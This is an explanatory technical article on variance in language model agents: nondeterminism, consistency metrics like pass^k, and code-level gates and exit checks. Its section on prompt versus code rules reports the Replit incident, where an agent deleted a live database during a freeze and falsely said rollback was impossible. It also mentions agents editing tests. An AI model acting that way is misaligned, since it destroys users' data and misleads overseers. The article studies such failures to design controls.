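# Reducing variance in language model agents with tool limits, coded policies and context limits

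## Why an agent acts differently on the same task, and what code can fix

A language model agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop until its output marks the task as finished. The tools are software functions that, for example, look up a customer's record, send an email or run a command on a computer. An agent that gets the same task twice under the same conditions may call different tools, or the same tools in a different order, and may produce a different result. These differences are its run-to-run variance. Code around the model can reduce this variance by limiting the tools, checking actions against policy before they take effect, and controlling the text the model receives.

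Reducing variance is a separate goal from raising average success, since an agent can fail a task in the same way every time. Reducing rule violations is a third goal, since an agent that breaks an important rule in one run out of fifty may still have an excellent average success rate.

### The agent loop

The code that surrounds the model is the harness. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and stops it. Each step of a run goes like this:

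1. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model can read when it chooses its next step: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model generates a response. Often this is a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments.
3. The harness runs the function of that name with those arguments.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and goes back to the first step.

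The loop stops when the model answers without calling a tool, or when the harness reaches its step limit. In a customer service agent, the model's answer goes to the customer, whose reply starts the loop again.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give a notation for this. Let $C_k$ be the context at step $k$, $G_k$ the model's response and $R_k$ the result that comes back from the tool. In a harness that only ever adds text, the next context is

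$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k$$

where $\oplus$ joins one text to the end of another. Everything the model writes, and everything a tool returns, is therefore input to every later step. The record of a whole run, with its tool calls, arguments, states and final answer, is the trace.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in two settings, a shop and an airline. The airline setting has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent's instructions include a policy document. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the one correct end state for that task and checks that the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed.

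Under the cancellation policy, anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business class passengers may cancel for any reason, but economy passengers may cancel only if they bought travel insurance and have a reason it covers, meaning health or weather. If the passenger has already flown part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human.

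Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket three days ago without insurance and now wants to cancel because of a change of plan. The model should refuse. It first proposes a call to `get_reservation_details`, the harness runs it, and the booking date, cabin and insurance status are added to the context. The model then either explains the refusal or proposes a call to `cancel_reservation`. If it proposes the call, the harness runs it and the booking is cancelled, because the tool executes any well-formed call, even one that policy forbids. The policy document includes this warning: "The API does not check these for the agent".

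### Where the differences come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

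Random sampling alone can change what an agent does. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with only three tools and a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, GPT-5 took 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Mehta then repeated 20 of the questions five times each at temperature zero. Claude and Gemini took only one sequence per question, while Llama still averaged 2.3. No model's accuracy changed by more than two percentage points, even where the agents became more consistent.

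Output can vary even at temperature zero, mainly because the load on the server changes, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. A server processes many users' requests together as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. That order can change the result because computers keep a limited number of digits. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. Where two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding decides which one the model picks. Thinking Machines found that parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed, play no part when a model generates text.

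The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the model ran on low-level routines rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) lists two later methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, that address the same causes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses also change with the number and version of the graphics chips.

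Companies that rent a model over the internet can't use any of these remedies, because they don't control the server. They may not control the temperature either. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. An error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that a GPT-5 model rejected any value except the default of 1. If the same limit applied to the GPT-5 model in Mehta's experiment, the results for that model at different temperatures are weak evidence of temperature's effect.

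The request can vary too. In τ-bench the agent ran at temperature zero but the simulated customer ran at 1, so the same task reached the agent in different words each time. When a task description didn't specify how the customer wanted to pay, the simulated customer could also give different answers, and the database could end up in different states. Yao and colleagues rewrote their descriptions until each allowed only one outcome, but nobody edits real customers' requests this way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat sensitivity to wording ("cancel my subscription" against "end my plan") as a robustness problem, separate from consistency under identical conditions. The distinction is useful for repairs because a perfectly repeatable model could still treat the two phrasings differently.

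Tool results can also differ between runs. A flight search returns different seats an hour later, or a call times out in one run and succeeds in the next. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that such small differences can make runs diverge even when token selection is deterministic. τ-bench mostly removes this source of variance, because its database functions are deterministic and its policy document fixes the current time. At a real airline, the time changes between runs. A booking that is 23 hours old qualifies for cancellation but may not two hours later, so two runs can reach different decisions and both be correct.

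A small difference early in a run tends to grow, whatever caused it, because it stays in the context of every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, using three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) and two harnesses. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trace. With DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. Despite this delay, the spread in total scores between runs did not shrink in any configuration, and that model's average fell from 31.4% of tasks solved to 20.4%. Mehta's single-path results for Claude and Gemini look at odds with this, but those runs lasted about five steps, which gave an early difference far less time to grow than in a long coding run, and Mehta compared only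 the sequence of actions.

In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B was asked at temperature zero to add a method to Paginator, a component of the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and succeeded. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that after such a split, the agent no longer chooses its actions under the same conditions in both runs, so a later difference between them doesn't necessarily come from new randomness.

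Some differences in an agent's behavior don't need fixing. An airline's agent can look up either the customer or the reservation first, but whether it cancels the reservation matters a good deal. Mandl and colleagues make a similar design argument, which they illustrate with regulated software development. They argue that the useful question is which differences reach the official state of the process, and that a fixed check belongs at that point, while the steps before it can vary.

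### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

The cancellation policy in τ-bench is an instruction, which is text in the context that makes some responses more likely and others less. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from the agent's prompt, gpt-4o's success rate on the airline tasks dropped from 33.2% to 10.8%. The weaker gpt-3.5-turbo dropped only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so the policy had barely helped it. Newer models follow instructions better than these 2024 models, but instructions still only shift probabilities, so a model can follow a rule in one run and break it in the next.

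A deterministic control is a limit applied by code that always gives the same decision for the same input. τ-bench also contains some of these controls. In the shop setting, the tool that exchanges items first looks up the order, and if the order has not been delivered, it returns an error and changes nothing. The wording used by the model or the customer does not affect this check. The airline's cancellation tool could work the same way, since the booking time, cabin and insurance are all in the database. Such code can be wrong, but it will make the same error every time, which makes the error easier to find.

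An incident in July 2025 shows the difference at a larger scale. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for creating software by describing it, when the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the deletion came during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. By SaaStr's account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The agent wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and recovered it.

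The freeze existed only as text. SaaStr says that Replit's platform offered no way to enforce it, and that the agent had direct access to a single database used for both experiments and the live app. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because it is also generated text, from a system that had just been wrong about the rollback. One run can't establish a failure rate, but this one shows that repeated, emphatic instructions did not prevent an action that the agent's access allowed.

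Replit's main fix was to restrict the agent's access. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the company had begun to separate the development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect the production database indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, changes the agent made to the structure of the development database are applied to the production one. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval.

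### Three places where code can act

The loop has three points at which the harness, and not the model, has the last word.

The first is the set of tools. The harness determines which functions the agent can call and what each can reach. Replit's separation of databases is one example. An airline could likewise withhold the cancellation tool from an agent that only answers questions.

The second is policy, which the harness can enforce with a gate, a code check that allows or rejects each call the model proposes before it runs. For the airline, the gate would apply the 24-hour rule by comparing two timestamps.

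Third, the harness can control the context, which is what the model reads at each step. It can supply the current booking record, drop stale search results, or keep a list of the customer's requests. Such a list addresses failures like one Yao and colleagues saw, in which gpt-4o omitted requests that the customer had made at the start of a conversation.

None of this makes the model's output deterministic. With a gate on `cancel_reservation`, the customer with the uninsured economy ticket gets no cancellation in any run, as long as the booking stays unchanged. But the agent may respond to the rejection differently from run to run. In one run it may explain the rule and stop. In another it may offer to upgrade the booking and then cancel it, because the policy lets any passenger pay to change cabin and always allows business class bookings to be cancelled. The gate would correctly allow this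 second attempt, since the booking would by then be in business class. Both runs obey every rule but leave the database in different states.

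## Measuring variance before adding constraints

To find out whether a control such as a gate reduces run-to-run variance, a team needs to run the same tasks repeatedly, first without the control and then with it. Otherwise the team can mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the control.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system of several agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The developers removed one agent at a time and ran the system again on 624 patients. The removed agents all worked after the ranking was complete, so they couldn't affect it. But the share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, because each test called the ranking model again at a temperature of 0.3. Anyone who didn't know the order of the steps might have concluded that one of the removed agents had been making the rankings worse.

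A team can guard against this by first running its unmodified agent more than once and measuring how much the results differ. A later improvement means little if it is no larger than those differences.

### Setting up the repeated runs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the tasks, model version, temperature, instructions, tools and harness.
2. Restore the same starting state before every run.
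3. Run each task several times and save every trace.
4. Score the outcome, the path, the arguments and the cost separately, and count rule violations on their own.

Fixing the model's name isn't always enough. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested two models through OpenRouter and had to specify which provider would run each one, since OpenRouter could otherwise have switched providers. A provider outage also produced malformed responses unrelated to the agent. Dhage discarded these and resent the requests.

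The starting state matters because agents can change it. If an agent cancels a reservation in one run, the reservation will still be cancelled when the next run starts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) avoided this by resetting the databases and opening a separate tool session for every attempt in Thinkingbox, their test environment for business agents.

Mistakes in the scoring can look like mistakes by the agent. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Every model had higher average success on those 26 tasks than on the full set, but consistency did not reliably improve.

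If a language model grades the runs, its judgments vary too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, separates the grader's variance from the agent's. When GPT-5.4 repeated all the tasks three times, the standard deviation of its average score was 1.21 percentage points. When the grading model judged one fixed set of GPT-5.4's traces three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that grading can add almost as much noise as the agent. Code that compares the final database with the correct one avoids this problem.

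### Success in every run

Average success, the share of all runs that succeed, can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same few tasks from one that fails occasionally on every task. To distinguish them, τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, then pass^k for that task is $p^k$.

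In practice $p$ is unknown. Suppose the agent runs a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times. The standard estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of possible groups of $k$ runs, and the numerator is the number of those groups in which every run succeeded. The benchmark's score is the mean of this estimate over its tasks. With 14 successes in 20 runs and $k = 5$, the estimate is 2,002/15,504, or about 0.13.

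*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the shortcut $(c/n)^k$, which gives 0.17 here, is too high on average. Raising a number to the power *k* exaggerates lucky results more than it shrinks unlucky ones. The standard estimate doesn't have this bias.

The opposite measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It is useful when someone can check the results and keep a good one. But if an agent wrongly cancels a customer's booking, the customer doesn't benefit from the four other runs in which it would have acted correctly.

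Rabanser and colleagues also use a measure called outcome consistency. If $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's score is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the mean of these scores over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

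The following table compares three imaginary agents, using their true probabilities of success.

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves the same 7 tasks in 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| B: solves every task 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| C: never solves any task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Agents A and B have the same average but need different remedies. The developers of agent A can send its three impossible tasks to a person and let it handle the rest. Agent B can do every task, but nobody knows in advance which attempt will fail. Agent C is useless but gets a perfect consistency score, because consistency doesn't depend on correctness. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* also makes this point. A control that blocked every tool call could make any agent behave like agent C, so a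 consistency score should be reported with the average success rate.

A small number of runs also overstates outcome consistency. With five runs per task, many of agent B's tasks would by chance have measured success rates closer to 0% or 100% than their true rates, and its measured consistency would average 0.33 instead of 0.16. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would still average 0.2. Two consistency scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs per task.

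### Where real agents fall

Real agents fall between A and B. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel booking and car insurance. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%. It solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs and averaged about 36% on the rest. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, like agent B, it would have solved almost none of them 20 times in a row.

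The open models were much less dependable. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but solved only 17.6% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%. It solved 10.9% of the tasks every time and 89.4% at least once, so on nearly four tasks in five it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard show a similar gap. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested them on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten runs.

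The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time is relatively wider on harder tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the Claude Code harness, on planning and optimization problems. The agent solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once and seven in all three runs. It solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once and one in all three.

An average can hide these differences. *AgentLens* (2026), a test for coding agents, ran GLM-5.1 five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. But the agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its gains on some cases offset its losses on others. Agent B's average would likewise have a standard deviation of only about two percentage points on a test of 500 tasks. The standard deviations in *MM-ToolSandBox*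 were too small to change the ranking of the two models, so they support its comparison of their averages, but they don't show that either model handles a given task consistently.

A developer can also use mixed results across runs to identify which tasks need work on variance. For GLM-5.1, half of the test cases needed no such work.

### The same path, arguments and cost

Two runs can reach the same result in different ways. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines separate measures for the order of tool calls and for their arguments.

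Tool sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names from each pair of runs. For two lists $s$ and $s'$, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d(s,s')}{\max(|s|,|s'|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a list. The task's score is the mean over all pairs of runs. Suppose one airline run looks up the customer, looks up the reservation and cancels it, while another skips the customer lookup. One deletion separates lists whose longer member has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

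Argument consistency compares the calls that two runs make at the same step. If $F$ and $F'$ are the sets of argument names and values in those calls, the consistency is

$$\frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}$$

which is the number of arguments that both calls share, divided by the number of distinct arguments across the two. The score is the mean over all such pairs of calls. If two emails have the same recipient and subject but different messages, the calls share two arguments out of four distinct ones, and score 0.5.

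Yagubyan acknowledges a weakness in this measure. It matches calls by position, so an extra lookup at the start of one run shifts every later call by one place, and the arguments appear inconsistent even if the agent repeated them exactly.

Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email, producing 1,140 traces. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. Average tool sequence similarity was 0.87, and average argument consistency was 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final answers matched word for word, even among runs with identical tool sequences, so an automated test that compares answer text would fail nearly every time.

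Only the similarity of tool sequences between runs predicted success. Agents were correct in 90.2% of runs when this similarity was at least 0.90, and in 61.2% when it was lower. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness. Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another when the lookup ignored capitalization.

Part of the link between similarity and success comes from the scoring, because Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if the agent had called every required tool. An agent that sometimes left one out would automatically score lower on both. Arguments still matter despite this result, since a different reservation number in an airline agent could cancel another passenger's trip. It makes sense to score identifiers, dates and amounts of money separately from free text, where variation is usually acceptable.

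Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests comparing the first two calls of each live run with a reference trace. This would provide a warning signal with little computation, but the tasks were short. Even the hard ones averaged only three calls, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. The study by Bjarnason and colleagues gives better evidence that long runs diverge early, since its coding runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the trace.

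The strictest measure is what Dhage calls the reproducibility rate, the share of runs whose whole trace matches the commonest trace. If $n_\tau$ is the number of runs with trace $\tau$, and $N$ is the number of runs in total, it is

$$\frac{\max_\tau n_\tau}{N}$$

Dhage ran two small models 100 times on each of two four-step tasks, without any controls. The tasks were to calculate expected losses on 12 loans and to classify the clauses of a contract. The success rate was at least 97% in every case. The reproducibility rate was 0.91 and 0.79 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only 0.42 and 0.56 for Gemma-3-27B, mostly because the traces included a written plan whose wording varied. A team that uses this measure has to decide beforehand which parts of the trace matter.

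Cost needs its own score because an agent can reach the right answer in every run while using far more computation in some than in others. Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource, such as time, money or number of calls, by its mean. They average these ratios and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

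where $R$ is the set of resources. They calculate this from successful runs only, so that runs which failed early don't distort it.

### Changes between 2024 and 2026

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the setting was available. The tasks came from the corrected τ-bench airline set and from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

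Average success rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well the agent's stated confidence matched its results. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. They were better at choosing the same kinds of action in each run than at performing them in the same order.

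Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, and so vary more between runs. The formula may also contribute, since a weak model gets credit for consistency on tasks that it fails every time. A team therefore can't assume that switching to a more capable model will reduce variance.

By contrast, the newest models broke far fewer of τ-bench's rules than the older ones, based on a language model's review of the traces. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues left violations out of the overall score, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic one.

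One proposed explanation for the larger improvement on τ-bench is that its tasks are more structured, which would make consistent behavior easier. That would be encouraging for anyone planning to add structure in code, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty and subject, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of structure.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran a full set of 500 software repair tasks ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in one harness, for example, scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran each version of an agent only once could therefore see a five-point gain from a change that had no effect.

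They give a formula for the number of repetitions. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest improvement worth detecting, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the score between repetitions of the whole test. Each version then needs

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

repetitions. The two $z$ values depend on how much risk of error the team will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, they add up to about 2.8. With the median $\sigma$ in the study, 1.5 points, detecting an improvement of two points takes nine repetitions. An improvement of one point takes 36, and an improvement of five points takes only two.

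Each repetition here covers all 500 tasks, so nine repetitions take 4,500 runs for each version of the agent. Using fewer tasks doesn't reduce the total. With 50 similar tasks, $\sigma$ would rise to about 4.7 points because chance would affect the average more, and each version would need about 90 repetitions, or about 4,500 runs again.

This calculation covers chance differences between runs of the same tasks. A company usually wants to know how the agent will do on next month's requests, and for that it also matters which tasks happened to be in the test. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, the variance of the average success rate $\bar p$ is

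$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{NM}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks, and $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. Agent A has no variance between runs, but if ten tasks are a random sample of its work, its average still has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, however often it repeats them.

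In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% range of 43% to 53%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, which widened the range to about 34% to 63%.

The same reasoning applies to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the existing data. Each draw should select whole tasks with all their runs, because drawing individual runs would treat 20 attempts at one cancellation as 20 different cancellations. However, if only a fixed set of tasks is of interest, such as a checklist that every new version must pass, then only the variance between runs matters.

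Comparing two versions on the same tasks makes better use of the data, because some tasks are hard for both versions and their difficulty cancels out. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use two tests of this kind. McNemar's test counts $b$, the number of tasks that only the new version solves in every run, and $c$, the number that only the old version does. It then calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

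A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If a new gate makes 12 tasks dependable and three others undependable, the value is 5.4, which is unlikely to be chance. If eight become undependable instead of three, the value falls to 0.8, which could easily be chance. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task instead, so it can detect an improvement from one success in three attempts to two.

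Measuring each task separately also reveals declines that an average hides. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after additional training, on 104 tasks from a bank's internal support desk. Average success rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed success rate fell on 28 tasks. With only 20 runs per task, some of those declines were probably due to chance, but a team would want to examine them before replacing the old version.

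Repeated runs can also show that a task needs a clearer description before a control is added. In Yagubyan's experiment, argument consistency was 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", and 0.72 on the others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state exactly what counted as success. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for the GPT-5 agent, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5.

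Removing randomness from the model's output had less predictable effects. With temperature zero and server software that removed the effect of batch size, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two small models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22% to 17% for Qwen-3VL-8B. To make the instructions clearer, the researchers took the missing details from the code that graded the tasks. A real company would not have that code, so its agent would have to ask the customer.

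## Deciding which steps code fixes and which the model chooses

Once developers have used repeated runs to find where an agent's behavior varies, they can decide which choices to take away from the model. The table lists designs from the loosest, in which the model chooses every step, to the tightest, in which ordinary code carries out the whole procedure and calls the model only for small tasks or not at all.

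| Design | What code fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Free loop | The available tools and the step limit | The steps, their order, their arguments and the result |
| Free loop with an exit check | The conditions a result must meet | The path, and which of the acceptable results the agent reaches |
| Validated plan | Which plans may go ahead | The choice among valid plans, and the steps themselves unless code also enforces the plan |
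| State machine with one tool per state | The order of the steps and the tool for each | The arguments, the wording and the number of retries |
| Procedure run by code | The whole path | The output of any model calls inside the procedure |

A state machine is a fixed set of named steps and permitted moves between them. Developers can combine it with other designs. For example, an airline might use a free loop to answer questions about baggage and a state machine to handle cancellations.

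### Steps that need no judgment

A free loop leaves even routine work to the model. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues against this with the example of fetching a list of web pages. A three-line loop in code fetches every page exactly once, while a model may fetch the first page again, skip the fifth or stop early.

Small error rates build up over a long run. If a run takes $n$ decisions and the model makes each one correctly with probability $q$, the chance that all of them are correct is $q^n$. With $q = 0.99$, that is 82% for 20 decisions and 37% for 100. A better model raises $q$, but the chance of a run with no errors still falls as runs get longer.

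This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. It also supports moving a decision into code only if the developers know the right next step in advance. They can write code to calculate how many hours ago a customer booked, but they need a model to interpret the customer's request.

### Checking the result before it takes effect

Mandl and colleagues leave the model free to choose its path and put a check at the end of it. Their notation, which they developed for software projects, also fits the airline's cancellations:

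- $s^-$ is the accepted state before the model starts. Here it is the booking record, the current time and the policy in force.
- $B$ is the variation space, the part of the process in which the model is free. It covers the conversation and the lookups.
- $y$ is the result, such as a proposal to cancel a particular reservation.
- $\pi(y)$ is the projection, which keeps only the properties of the result that later steps use. For a cancellation these are the reservation number, the action and the refund.
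- $C$ is the set of exit conditions.
- $G$ is the exit check, which compares $\pi(y)$ with $C$.
- $s^+$ is the new accepted state, in which the reservation is cancelled.

The process runs

$$s^- \rightarrow B \rightarrow G \rightarrow s^+$$

and two results count as equivalent if they have the same projection:

$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

The check accepts a result only if its projection satisfies the conditions:

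$$G(s^-, \pi(y)) = \text{accept} \iff \pi(y) \models C$$

For the airline, $C$ is the cancellation policy described earlier, which requires that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip and that the booking meets at least one of the grounds for cancelling.

The earlier customer with the uninsured economy ticket meets none of those grounds. In one run the agent looks up the customer and then the reservation, while in another it goes straight to the reservation. If both runs then propose the same cancellation, their results are equivalent, and $G$ rejects both. The different lookups don't matter because no later step uses them.

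Mandl and colleagues put the check where a difference between runs could affect later steps, and always before an irreversible effect. Lookups change nothing, so the agent can make several without a check. A cancellation frees the seat, and the airline may sell it to someone else within minutes, so the check has to run before `cancel_reservation` rather than at the end of the conversation.

Sometimes the harness can delay the effect instead. A database can hold a group of changes and either commit them all or discard them all. A refund through a separate card company usually can't be held this way. If the refund was a mistake, the airline would need a step that compensates for it, such as rebooking the passenger, which works only while seats are left.

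How much freedom the model should have depends on how easy its results are to check and whether they are reversible. Mandl and colleagues recommend a wide variation space with automatic acceptance when results are easy to check and reverse, and a strict check just before the action when its effect is easy to check but irreversible, as with the cancellation. Results that are hard to check but reversible can go ahead, and people can review all or a sample of them afterwards. If a result is both hard to check and irreversible, a person should approve it, or the process should not use a model at that point.

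Choosing $\pi$ and $C$ is the hard part. In an example by Mandl and colleagues, a coding agent has to make a payment system reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). Two runs produce differently structured code that passes all seven exit conditions, so their results count as equivalent. Another run produces working code that the check rejects because it uses a software library the company has not approved. However, nobody specified whether the system should accept lowercase IBANs, so two accepted versions could behave differently. The agent also must not be able to edit the tests, or it could change the standard its work has to meet.

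Even complete conditions may allow several outcomes, such as the refusal and the business class upgrade described earlier. To reduce this variation, Mandl and colleagues suggest narrowing the variation space, moving more of the reasoning into fixed rules, comparing several runs or adding human review. They present a design argument without measurements and have no general method for deriving $\pi$ from a company's requirements.

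Commercial coding agents put their checks in different places. According to the product documentation that Mandl and colleagues compared in October 2026, Claude Code can intercept individual actions before they run. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a separate branch (an isolated line of changes to the code) and cannot approve or merge its own work. When a person or a second model approves an action or a change, the check itself can vary between runs.

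### Plans that the model must follow

An exit check doesn't help the agent find a correct path. Developers can ask the model to write a plan first, but the agent may not follow the plan even when it is in the context.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four sets of tasks. On three sets, covering simulated household chores, web pages and software repair, the agents carried out all their planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On the fourth, also on the web, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of plans with six or seven.

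These percentages are approximate because a rule-based program matched actions to planned steps. On a sample of 100 runs, the program's agreement with two human judges was low, though about as high as the judges' agreement with each other.

Average success generally rose when code enforced the plan's structure. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the household tasks with the plan in its context, and 84% when code divided the work into subgoals and handed them out in order. It reached 92% when code ran several candidate plans and kept the best, but that gave it several attempts at each task. On software repair, its best result was 44%, up from 36%. Results also depended on how the plan was structured, and DeepSeek-V4 completed only 56% of the household tasks with a plan it could not revise. Oota and colleagues repeated each test three times and reported how much the averages varied, which doesn't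 show whether the agents handled any given task the same way each time.

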